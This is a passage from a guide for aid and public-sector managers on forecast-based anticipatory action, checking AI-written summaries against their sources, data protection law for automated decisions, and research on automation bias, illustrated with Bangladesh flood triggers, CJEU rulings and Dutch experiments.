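Agencies can reduce the cost of false alarms by choosing help that is useful even if no disaster follows. A review of Niger's drought trigger, published by Anticipation Hub, describes activities chosen this way, which aid workers call a "no-regrets" basis. In the example, if the $1 million of help is worth $400,000 to people whether or not it floods, the net cost is $600,000 and the threshold falls to 15%.

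The rule treats every decision as separate, which is a serious limitation in aid work. People who have moved their cattle unnecessarily three times may not move them a fourth time, so early action would avert less loss. If L fell to $2 million, the threshold would rise to 50%.

It also assumes that the agency can pay every time. Suppose the agency has only $1 million for the season. Spending it in June on a 30% chance averts $1.2 million in losses on average, while saving it for an 80% chance in August would avert $3.2 million. No one knows in June whether an 80% forecast will come in August, but a high threshold can make sense when money is short.

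Money is also a poor measure of some losses. There is no agreed price for a life. If a shopkeeper's stock is worth more than a poor family's only cow, an agency that counts only dollars will protect the stock first, even though the family would go hungry without the cow.

Finally, the forecast has to predict the event that hurts people. GAD's *Malawi Dry Spell Anticipatory Action Trigger QA review* reports that the trigger's developers could detect most dry spells, but only with a very high rate of false alarms. Their analysis also found no good evidence that dry spells coincided with need. If they don't, L is close to zero and even a perfect forecast of dry weather would not justify spending.

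### Bangladesh's flood trigger

The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, coordinates a framework for monsoon floods on the Jamuna. Agencies agree in advance which forecast will release money from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund, how much each agency will get and what they will do with it. According to OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025), the framework was activated in 2020 and 2024.

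The 2020 version had two stages. The *readiness trigger* was met when the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a worldwide river model that gives probabilities, forecast ten days ahead a more than 50% chance that the flow at Bahadurabad would stay above 100,000 cubic metres a second for three days. The river is expected to reach that flow about once in five years. The *action trigger* was met when a five-day forecast from Bangladesh's flood centre put the water level at 20.35 metres or higher, which is at least 0.85 metres above the government's danger level.

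Residents said that they leave home once water covers the floor, which happens at about one metre above the danger level. The national centre's five-day forecasts were wrong by 15 to 30 centimetres on average, so the planners set the trigger 15 centimetres lower, at 0.85 metres. They accepted some extra false alarms to miss fewer floods.

A two-stage trigger lets agencies take low-cost steps on weaker evidence. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Triggering Anticipatory Action for Floods in Nepal* describes a similar framework, which allows agencies to spend about 3% of the money at the readiness stage. In October 2022 they used $90,000 of $3.2 million to send warnings and move supplies. The action trigger followed five days later and let them spend the rest.

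Managers need to read the two Bangladeshi forecasts differently. GloFAS gives a probability, which they can compare with a threshold such as 25%. The national forecast gives a single water level. If that level is 20.40 metres and the error can be 30 centimetres either way, the river may peak anywhere from 20.10 to 20.70 metres, so it may or may not pass the trigger level. Managers can't tell from the forecast level alone how likely the river is to pass it.

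#### How good the forecasts were

Hassan's report includes a back-test from 1987 onwards. The GloFAS flow reached the readiness level five times, and the water level at the gauge went on to meet the action criteria in two of those cases. The gauge also met the criteria three times without a readiness signal, so the readiness stage missed three of the five activations.

The report gives the first of these results as 40% in one line and 30% in another. Only 40% matches the counts, which is a good reason to ask for counts. Even that figure is weak evidence because it is based on five cases, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 85%.

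*A decision‐led evaluation approach for flood forecasting system developments* (2023) tested two versions of GloFAS on Bangladesh's rivers for the years 1999 to 2018. Both had limited skill for the most extreme floods, though there were too few of these to draw a firm conclusion. On the Brahmaputra, the upper course of the Jamuna, the older version did better than the newer one. Adjusting the warning threshold to the lead time reduced false alarms but increased missed floods, the same trade-off as in the housing office.

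More notice usually means a less reliable forecast. At one of Nepal's two gauges, past forecasts had never reached the 70% readiness threshold four to seven days ahead. In October 2022, a forecast there reached it a week before the peak.

#### What happened in 2020

On 4 July, GloFAS gave a 50% chance that the river would pass the five-year flow after 14 July. The national forecast that day showed the water going down, but it covered only the next five days, so the two did not conflict. The readiness stage began that afternoon, and within four hours the emergency fund released its money to the agencies. On 11 July the national forecast put the water above the trigger level on 15 July, which allowed the agencies to start sending cash to households.

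The river passed the trigger level on 14 July, a day sooner than forecast, and stayed above it for six and a half days. Hassan found that the national forecasts were accurate to within 15 centimetres up to three days ahead, but those for four and five days ahead were 30 to 40 centimetres too low. An error that always goes one way is a bias, and forecasters can correct it. A range of "plus or minus 30 centimetres" hides the bias because it suggests that the river is as likely to peak below the forecast as above it.

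Forecasting where the water would do most harm was harder. The agencies' tool predicted serious damage in 133 unions, Bangladesh's smallest administrative units, and the national centre's flood map later implied 129. The totals were close, but the tool predicted 24 unions in Kurigram district against the map's 41, and 55 in Jamalpur against the map's 39. Nobody surveyed the ground to check which was more accurate.

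In a later survey, about 81% of the people who had received help said the flood had affected them severely, and another 18% said slightly. Few payments therefore went to people who escaped the flood. A survey of recipients cannot identify the people in Kurigram whom the agencies should have helped but didn't.

#### Whether early cash helped

In 2020 the World Food Programme sent 23,434 households 4,500 taka each, about two weeks' food spending, by mobile phone. More than half received it on 14 July, about three days before the flood peak at Bahadurabad. For the 2019 floods, cash from the same fund arrived 100 days after the peak.

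In *The Importance of Being Early*, Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) compared these households with others on the same lists who got nothing because they had no working account with bKash, the only payment company the programme used. Three months later, children in the paid households were 5% more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before. Respondents in those households were also 62% less likely to recall going a whole day without food during the flood.

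The payments were not assigned at random. People with working accounts may have differed from the rest in income or wealth, which the researchers could not check, and memories of hunger are less reliable than records made at the time. The paid households also evacuated people and livestock more often. The money may have paid for this, or receiving it may have warned them of the danger.

The 2024 activation allowed a stronger test. In *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 300 villages in Bangladesh to receive 5,000 taka at one of three times: two days before the flood's peak, about one month after, or about two months after. They ran a similar trial with two groups in Nepal in 2022.

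A few weeks after the flood, the households in Bangladesh that already had the cash relied less on measures such as cutting meals than those due to be paid at one month. They were also more satisfied with life and had borrowed about $9 less. They scored slightly higher for the variety and frequency of food, but that difference could have been due to chance. Once the other households were paid, they caught up with the early group but did not overtake it.

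These results measure the gain from paying early instead of late, so the threshold for paying is calculated differently. If the agency would send the same cash after a flood anyway, early payment wastes money only when no flood comes. The agency should pay early when p × (the gain from being early) exceeds (1 − p) × (the cost of the cash), where p is the probability of a flood. If being early is worth as much as the cash, the threshold is 50%.

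The trial did not test whether forecasts pick the right people, because all three groups joined the list before the flood. The World Food Programme acknowledges in its summary of the trials that acting sooner can make targeting less accurate. In Bangladesh in 2024, floodwater entered the homes of 39% of surveyed households, 14% evacuated and 88% reported harm to health. An evaluator will therefore conclude that most of the cash missed its target if they count only flooded homes, but that nearly all of it reached the right people if they count harm to health.

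### Doubt in numbers and in words

Officials sometimes leave out the range around a figure because they fear that showing it will reduce public trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments that tested this fear with 5,780 people in total, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants noticed the uncertainty when they were told about it. Their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was given in words rather than numbers.

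"Between 20.1 and 20.7 metres" is therefore a better line for a flood bulletin than "there is some uncertainty about this figure". Readers can also compare the range with a threshold. However, the experiments were about public trust in facts on subjects such as immigration, and did not test whether a range helps aid managers make better decisions.

Language models can also express uncertainty in words. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) reviews research on this, including an experiment by Kim and colleagues. People in the experiment were less likely to accept a wrong answer when it began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depended on the wording.

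Hedges such as "I'm not sure" help readers only if they mark the statements that are more likely to be wrong. A model generates these phrases in the same way as any other words, and it may leave one out of a false statement or add one to a true statement. An agency can test the hedges by taking 50 hedged statements and 50 plain ones from past summaries and checking whether the plain ones were right more often. If they weren't, staff should ignore the hedges.

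### Why fluent text is no sign of confidence

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, and likely wording can be false. Because the model learned from smooth paragraphs, it can produce one even when the source material is thin. Unlike a careful analyst's writing, its prose may not become more hesitant where the evidence runs out.

Until recently, a clear and well-organised report usually meant that somebody had understood the subject, so readers had reason to treat clarity as a sign of competence. Welzel and Vincent draw on an argument from earlier work that AI text can imitate such signs without the understanding behind them.

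Summaries also lose expressions of doubt as they get shorter. In an invented example, a field report reads, "Local radio says that up to 40 villages may be cut off; we have confirmed six." A summary might read, "Flooding has cut off 40 villages." The summary is easier to read, but it omits the source of the claim, the words "up to" and "may", and the only confirmed number.

Editing an AI draft does not remove its influence. Welzel and Vincent gave 47 people writing tasks with or without AI suggestions. Those who saw a complete suggested answer wrote text closer to it in wording and sentiment. All the suggestions were accurate, so the study does not show that people adopt errors. But an officer who rewrites an AI draft in their own words may keep its confident tone, and the next reader will take that confidence for the officer's own judgement.

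### Checking a summary against its sources

A manager might receive a summary like this invented one: "In July 2024, agencies in Bangladesh reached 478,140 people with cash four days before the flood. A randomised trial found that early cash improved food security, with lasting benefits." It reads well, and each part resembles something in a real document. The documents are Financial Protection Forum's slide presentation *Anticipatory Action in Bangladesh* (2025), ReliefWeb's notice *Anticipatory Action Activation Bangladesh, July 2024*, and the trial.

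| Claim | What the source supports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 478,140 people reached with cash | Financial Protection Forum gives 478,140 people reached; WFP gives almost 90,000 households paid by phone, about five people each | Plausible |
| Four days before the flood | ReliefWeb has the *activation* four days ahead; Christian and colleagues have the *cash* two days before the peak | Two events confused |
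| Early cash improved food security | Better on some measures, compared with households paid later | Too strong |
| Lasting benefits | Differences had largely disappeared by September 2024 | Wrong |

A reader can check an AI-written summary by splitting it into single claims, opening the source for each, finding the relevant passage and comparing details such as the number, the place, the date, who made the claim and how sure they were. A link at the end of a sentence does not prove that the source supports it. GANNET, for instance, credited a real UNICEF appeal with information that came from a different report. Welzel and Vincent warn that AI systems sometimes invent references, though they also report that clickable sources helped people reject wrong answers in an experiment by Kim and colleagues.

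The original may also be unclear. Christian and colleagues give both 18 June and 4 July as the date of the 2024 trigger. They may be giving the dates of the two stages, but they do not say so. A faithful summary would give both dates or neither.

Checking claims one by one cannot reveal what the summary left out. The manager in this example would never learn that the trial did not test targeting, which matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to expand the programme. The only way to find such omissions is to read at least one important source in full and ask what the summary should have mentioned.

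Few people have time to check every claim, so it makes sense to start with those that would change the decision if they were false, then check a random sample of the rest. If a reader checks 20 random claims from a large set of summaries and finds no errors, up to about 14% of the claims could still be wrong, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the reader checks 100 and finds no errors, the limit falls to about 3%.

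## Checking the rights of the people in the data

An agency that sends people cash in response to a flood forecast holds their names, phone numbers and family details. A recommendation can be accurate and still rely on data that the organisation had no right to use, or affect people who cannot see or dispute it. Checking for these problems takes some legal knowledge, but a caseworker or manager can ask most of the questions without being a lawyer.

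### What to establish before using a recommendation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the fullest set of rules on the subject. The five questions below cover its main requirements. They are answered for the invented housing office and for an agency with a list of households to pay before a flood.

| Question | Housing office | Flood payments |
|---|---|---|
| What is the legal basis? | The law that tells the office to pay housing benefit | Often the agency's mandate or people's vital interests |
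| Why did someone first collect the data? | The tax authority collected incomes to assess tax | Another agency surveyed households for a food programme |
| Are any of the data sensitive? | A note about a claimant's hospital stay | Disability, ethnicity |
| Who else receives them? | The company that runs the model | A mobile payment company, perhaps the government |
| How can a person see, correct or contest the result? | A request for their data, then an appeal | A complaints desk or hotline |

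The GDPR allows an organisation to use personal data only on one of six grounds: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests that the person's rights do not outweigh. A public office normally relies on its public task, which must have a basis in law.

An organisation may not reuse data in a way that is incompatible with the purpose for which it was collected. For example, a law may let the housing office use tax records to check benefit claims. That does not automatically allow it to use the same records to predict which tenants will fall behind with their rent.

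The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, to genetic data, and to biometric data that identify a person. The same protection covers data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership. It does not cover nationality, sex, age or income, although misuse of these data can also harm people.

Organisations must also keep personal data accurate. The claimant whose reporting date a clerk mistyped can ask for a copy of her data, see that it lists two late reports instead of one, and have the office correct the record.

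### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Most systems in public offices produce a score for a person to act on, so it matters whether the score itself can count as the decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) answered this question for credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

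A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied a negative assessment of her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose which facts it had used and how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

The CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU therefore held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA could deny having made a decision and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

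Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A public body will usually need to rely on a law, which the Court held must include safeguards. People must be able to reach a human, give their view and challenge the decision. The organisation must use sound statistical methods and act to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. The Court left the German court to decide whether Germany's law on scoring was good enough.

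If the housing model flags 1,140 claims and the caseworkers suspend payment on 1,100 of them, the flag determines the outcome in almost every case. If they look into all the flags and suspend payment on 150, the caseworkers are probably making the decisions. The Court did not set a percentage. Its case involved a separate agency and lender, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to a score and a caseworker in the same office. But the office would gain little from this distinction, because if its caseworkers add nothing, the whole process from record to suspension is automated anyway.

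The effect on the person matters too. A flag that only leads to a phone call about a payslip is unlikely to count as significant, but one that automatically stops the rent money almost certainly would.

### What the organisation has to explain

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) explains what this means. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

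The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be short and clear enough for her to understand which data the company used and to contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard. The Court suggested that telling a person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

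The housing office could write to its claimant: "We flagged your claim because our records show two late reports and a last review 20 months ago. We would not have flagged it if they had shown only one late report, or a review in the past 13 months." Under the formula given earlier, one late report gives a score of 0.10 and a review 13 months ago gives 0.148, both below the threshold of 0.15.

The claimant can use this letter. She knows that she reported one of the changes on time, so she can dispute the date. She can also object that the office, not she, decides when to review her claim.

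A letter like this explains only one case, so it cannot show whether the model flags one group more than another or whether past reviewers chose their cases fairly. It may also help people avoid being flagged, as the families in Jordan did by registering their cars in a neighbour's name.

The claimant also has to trust that the letter is true. An expert appointed by the court in Vienna wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the company's account. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list of disclosures, but it ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally refused access in such cases was therefore incompatible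 with the GDPR. A manager buying a model should make sure the contract gives the office enough information to explain its decisions.

This right to an explanation applies to automated decisions. If a caseworker really decides, the claimant can still ask for her data and use the ordinary appeal, but she may have no right under Article 15 to an explanation of the model's logic. An organisation can avoid some duties by adding a person to the process, so it is important to check what that person actually does.

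### What counts as meaningful human involvement

The GDPR does not define human involvement. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities revised in 2018 require more than a token gesture. They call for a person who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through *profiling*, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The Act sets no threshold for how much profiling is too much. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations that classify particular kinds of case as having meaningful human involvement or not.

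Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Act also moved the UK from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

| | EU GDPR | UK since 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Prohibited unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents | Generally allowed with safeguards |
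| The same decision using specially protected data | Needs explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest, plus safeguards | Needs explicit consent, or substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority |
| What the person can ask for | An explanation, human intervention, and a chance to respond and contest | Information about the decision, human intervention, and a chance to respond and contest |

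The UK rules do not apply to decisions made before that date. On 31 March 2026 the data protection regulator, the ICO, opened a consultation on new guidance, so organisations should check for the final version. UK courts may take account of the two CJEU judgments but do not have to follow them. The UK has also loosened its rules on reusing personal data. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, organisations have much more room to repurpose it for developing AI.

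The Act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the result. A decision could therefore avoid being classed as entirely automated even if nobody ever used that opportunity.

Error rates can show when a human reviewer is involved only on paper. In the housing office, 14% of flags are right, so a caseworker who confirms 95% of them is almost certainly not reviewing them properly, however long she spends on each file. The manager can also check whether she sees more than the score and whether she acts before the claimant is affected. In the Dutch childcare case, the civil servant carried out the review only after payments had stopped.

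### Pending changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop this change.

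The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as announced in its *Digital rulebook* (2026). None of the GDPR amendments listed in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* changes Article 22. The Council's position is not yet law. Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin once its members agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so the change to Article 22 could return.

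The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that another amendment would let an organisation treat a person's request about their data as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention", for example when someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. An office might be tempted to apply this label to a claimant who keeps asking awkward questions about a model, but it would have to demonstrate the intention.

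### Why aid is different

Consent means little when refusing could leave someone without food, as when a mother must give her fingerprint to get a ration card. When people have no real choice, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Handbook on Data Protection in Humanitarian Action*, now in its third edition (2024), therefore advises agencies to consider other legal bases, such as people's vital interests or the public interest in carrying out a humanitarian mandate. The agency should still tell people what it will do with their data and let them object.

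Many international organisations, including UN agencies and the International Committee of the Red Cross, also have legal immunities that generally shield them from national courts and regulators, so a refugee usually has to rely on the organisation's own complaints procedure. A charity based in the EU remains bound by the GDPR, so two organisations in the same camp can hold the same list under different rules. Immunity can also protect refugees by helping an agency refuse a government's demand for its records, but it offers little protection for copies the agency has already given to others.

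The Inter-Agency Standing Committee, which coordinates UN agencies and other large aid organisations, published its *Operational Guidance on Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* (2023) to give them a common approach. The guidance covers personal data and other data that could endanger people. Under it, the humanitarian response as a whole, each sector (such as health or food) and each organisation should keep a register of the data they manage, assess possible harms before collecting or sharing data, and record incidents such as leaks. They should also agree an *information sharing protocol*, which sets out who may share what in that country and how sensitive each kind of data is. An overseer who receives a list from another agency should ask for this protocol first.

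OCHA's *Data Responsibility Guidelines*, revised in January 2025, apply similar principles to OCHA's own offices. They grade data by the harm that disclosure could do in a particular setting. For example, a list of clinics with their coordinates is useful public information in one country but could help an armed group choose targets in another.

These documents give staff a good basis for objecting to a careless transfer, but no outside regulator enforces them. A person whose data an agency misuses cannot sue under the guidance the way they could under the GDPR.

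### The Rohingya registration data

More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh in 2017 to escape attacks by Myanmar's army. From 2018, Bangladesh's government and the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) jointly registered the refugees in the camps. They recorded photographs, fingerprints and family details and issued cards that refugees needed to get aid.

In *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021), Human Rights Watch reported that Bangladesh had passed refugees' data to Myanmar's government, which used the data to assess who could return. By its count, Bangladesh had submitted at least 830,000 names, and Myanmar had reportedly agreed to accept about 42,000 of these people. Nearly all of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed said that staff had told them to register for aid and had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. A printed receipt recorded whether they had agreed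 to the sharing, but it was only in English, which few of them could read. Human Rights Watch also found that UNHCR had not carried out the full data impact assessment that its own policy required.

UNHCR denied any wrongdoing. It replied that staff had explained the purposes of the registration and had separately asked refugees whether Bangladesh could share their data with Myanmar. It said those who refused still received the card and the same help.

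Twenty-four interviews cannot show how many refugees misunderstood the question, and some may have agreed because they wanted Myanmar to recognise their right to return. But even if staff asked exactly as UNHCR described, someone who has come for a food card could easily believe that the card depends on the answer, and the form would record their "yes" without showing that they had misunderstood.

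UNHCR could have tested this by asking a random sample of refugees, a few days later, what they had agreed to. It could also have checked what share refused. If hardly anyone objects to sending their details to the government whose army they fled, staff should suspect that the question is not recording real consent.

### Finding one person in a table without names

Removing names is often not enough to protect people. In this invented example, an agency publishes a table showing how many households in one block of a camp it referred to a service for survivors of violence.

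| Head of household | Not referred | Referred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man under 60 | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Man 60 or over | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Woman under 60 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Woman 60 or over | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 54 | 6 | 60 |

The block has only one household headed by a woman of 60 or over. Her neighbours know who she is, so they can learn from the table that the agency referred her household. The single referral among older men is less revealing, because an outsider cannot tell which of the eight households it concerns. Small numbers are a warning sign, but the risk depends on what readers already know. A large number can reveal just as much. If the agency had referred all eight households headed by older men, readers would know that each one had been referred.

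Deleting the "1" in the woman's row does not hide it while the totals remain, because anyone can calculate 6 − 2 − 1 − 2 = 1. The agency could instead merge the two rows for women into one with 12 households, three of them referred. A neighbour would then know only that she is one of the 12. But if another report gives separate figures for women under 60, with 11 households and two referrals, subtracting these from the merged row reveals her referral again. Before publishing a table, someone has to compare it with the tables already in circulation.

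The same records can be personal data for one organisation and not for another. Lewis Silkin describes a CJEU judgment, *EDPS v SRB*, and draft guidelines based on it. Under these, data without names may fall outside data protection rules for an independent recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A research institute abroad may be in that position, but a camp official who has the list of households is not, because the list can be used to identify people.

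### When checking for bias needs sensitive data

Merging the rows protects the older woman, but it hides whether the agency reaches older women. Data protection law requires organisations to collect no more data than they need, but anyone testing a model for discrimination has to know which group each person belongs to. The Dutch tax office broke the law by keeping data on dual nationality, but it could not have measured whether its model treated foreigners worse without some record of nationality.

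The EU has now widened the exception for such tests. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems process specially protected data to find and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with Article 4a, which also covers deployers and the providers of other AI systems and models. The legislators gave the example of bias in scoring tools for public permits or licences, which can keep some groups from using public services.

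The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must use strong security, limit and document access, and record why it needed the data. It may not pass the data to other parties, and must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Article 4a does not require deployers and providers of other systems to test for bias, so an office can avoid finding out about bias by not testing.

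In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that this use of sensitive data stay limited to what is strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards, as the National Law Review reports.

How much sensitive data is "strictly necessary" is partly a statistical question. Suppose the housing office's model wrongly flags 10% of correct claims in one ethnic group and 15% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, the office needs about 700 correct claims from each group. Detecting a gap between 10% and 11% would take nearly 15,000 from each, more than all the office's claims in the earlier example. The manager therefore has to decide how large a gap would matter before anyone can calculate how much sensitive data the test requires.

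The safeguards also make some checks harder. The office may not share the data with other parties, so an outside auditor would probably have to send the office a test to run and receive only the totals, as the journalists did in Amsterdam. If the office deletes the data after correcting a bias, it would have to collect them again to check whether the correction had lasted, which it did not in Amsterdam. Tests by sex, age or nationality are simpler because these are not specially protected categories, although the ordinary GDPR rules still apply.

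In aid work, the danger of recording people's ethnicity can outweigh its value for checking whether a system treats groups fairly. If an armed group is killing members of a minority, a list of that minority's members is dangerous however well the aid agency secures it. The agency might reasonably decide not to record ethnicity and accept that it cannot calculate error rates for each ethnic group. It can still interview people in different places about who is missing from the aid list, without recording names.

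## Accepting, changing or rejecting a recommendation

Even a caseworker who knows how the office got its data, how often the system's flags are wrong and what rights the claimant has must still decide what to do with each file. She can do this in five steps: form her own view, compare it with the recommendation, look for facts the system did not have, decide, and record the reason.

### One file, step by step

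In this invented case, the housing office has set its software to recommend suspending payment on every claim it flags. A warehouse worker has reported three changes late, and the office last reviewed his claim 10 months ago. Under the formula given earlier, z = −4 + 2.4 + 0.5 = −1.1, so his score is about 0.25.

The caseworker reads the file before she looks at the score. The claimant's payslips match the income he declared in eight of the ten months since the review, and the payslips for March and April are missing. She writes, "Probably correct. Need two payslips." Without this note, she might not notice if the score later changed her mind.

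Her view is not fully independent, because she receives only flagged claims and so knows what the software recommends for each one. The office could add some randomly chosen unflagged claims and not tell her which claims were flagged until she has written down her view. It could also use her reviews of the unflagged claims to estimate how many overpayments the software misses.

She then opens the recommendation. The score of 0.25 means that about one in four such claims is overpaid, which is consistent with "probably correct". She disagrees only with the suspension, because a flag like this justifies reviewing the claim but not stopping the rent money. If she would reject nearly every suspension for this reason, the rule is at fault, and she should raise it with the manager instead of overriding it one claim at a time.

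Next she looks for facts the system did not have. A fact is a good reason to depart from the recommendation if it bears on whether the office overpaid, the model has not already counted it, and someone else can check it. The missing payslips meet all three conditions. She changes the recommendation by continuing the payments and asking the claimant to send the payslips within two weeks. They arrive and match, so she closes the file. If they had shown undeclared overtime, she would have used them to calculate the debt.

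Her record reads: "Before seeing score: probably correct, two payslips missing. Software recommended suspension. Payments continued. Payslips received 11 May, all ten months match. Closed." Another person could check every part of it, so this is a justified override.

A colleague with the same file might close it without asking for anything and write, "Reviewed only 10 months ago. Sounded honest on the phone." This override is unjustified. The score already includes the 10 months, so the colleague is counting them twice, and nobody can check how honest a voice sounded. The claim was correct, but that was likely with a score of 0.25, so the result does not justify the reasoning.

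A drawback of forming a view first is that people may then hold on to it. None of the experiments described below tested these five steps, so the case for them rests on reasoning.

### The legal risk of always agreeing

An official who accepts every recommendation may also be acting unlawfully. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for the UK public sector, describes two relevant rules of administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers. Officials with discretion must think about each case and may not *fetter* their discretion, for example by blindly following a departmental policy. They also may not hand a power to an outside party unless the legislation allows it.

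An official who follows the office's own model without thinking risks breaking the first rule. If a vendor built the model and chose the threshold, the office may in effect have let a company decide whose payments stop, and so risks breaking the second rule.

Zerilli and colleagues say only that uncritical reliance on such tools "probably" breaches these principles. They found that such reliance had not become a major legal concern in France, Germany, the United States, India, Australia or Canada, though they expect more litigation over public-sector algorithms.

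Part of the guide's advice conflicts with its warning. It recommends that staff be "effectively barred" from interfering with the output of tasks that computers do better. This rule makes sense for adding up ten months of payslips. But if an office applied it to the decision to suspend, its officials would lose the discretion that the law requires them to use.

A specific written reason helps to show that an official considered the case. The same entry, "agree with system", on 300 files in a row suggests that the official did not consider each one.

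### Do people defer to software?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Selective adherence* is the tendency to follow a recommendation more readily when it fits existing beliefs, including stereotypes. A caseworker with automation bias approves wrong flags against any claimant, while one who adheres selectively approves those that fit their beliefs about the claimant and catches the others.

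Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for both in three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants played members of a school board who had to choose which of three new teachers would lose her job. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her performance. The researchers told about half the participants that an algorithm had produced the score, and the rest that human consultants had. They told everyone that the score was 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

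| | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Study 2, March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Study 3, February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most participants instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. The differences in the first two studies are small enough to be due to chance, and the civil servants were clearly less willing to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants. These results are good evidence against a strong automation bias in this task. They don't rule out a modest one, because the combined results of the first two studies are compatible with the algorithm raising the share of participants who followed the recommendation from 10.5% to nearly 15%.

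The experiments also had no right answer, so they don't show whether people overrule the right numbers. If the score really was 95% accurate, the nine in ten people who rejected it may have trusted it too little. The results do show that people will overrule a number when they have a written reason to.

#### Stereotypes and a scandal

In the second and third studies, the researchers also changed the name of the lowest-scoring teacher for about half the participants, from a typical Dutch surname to El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan background. They analysed only the answers of participants of Dutch descent.

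In the second study, 12.3% of participants followed the low score when the teacher had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. This difference is the evidence for selective adherence, and it is fairly weak. It is statistically significant on the one-sided test the researchers had planned (p = 0.042), but not on the more usual two-sided test (p = 0.083). Most of the difference came from participants who thought the consultants had produced the score, of whom 12.9% followed it when the teacher had the Moroccan name and 6.2% when she had a Dutch one. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the shares were 11.6% and 10.6%. The study was too small to establish that these two gaps differ, but it offers little direct evidence of selective adherence to an algorithm's scores.

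The pattern reversed among the civil servants, who followed the low score for 5.0% of teachers with the Moroccan name and 8.3% of those with a Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the most plausible reason is the childcare benefits scandal, over which the Dutch government had resigned a few weeks earlier. A third of the participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

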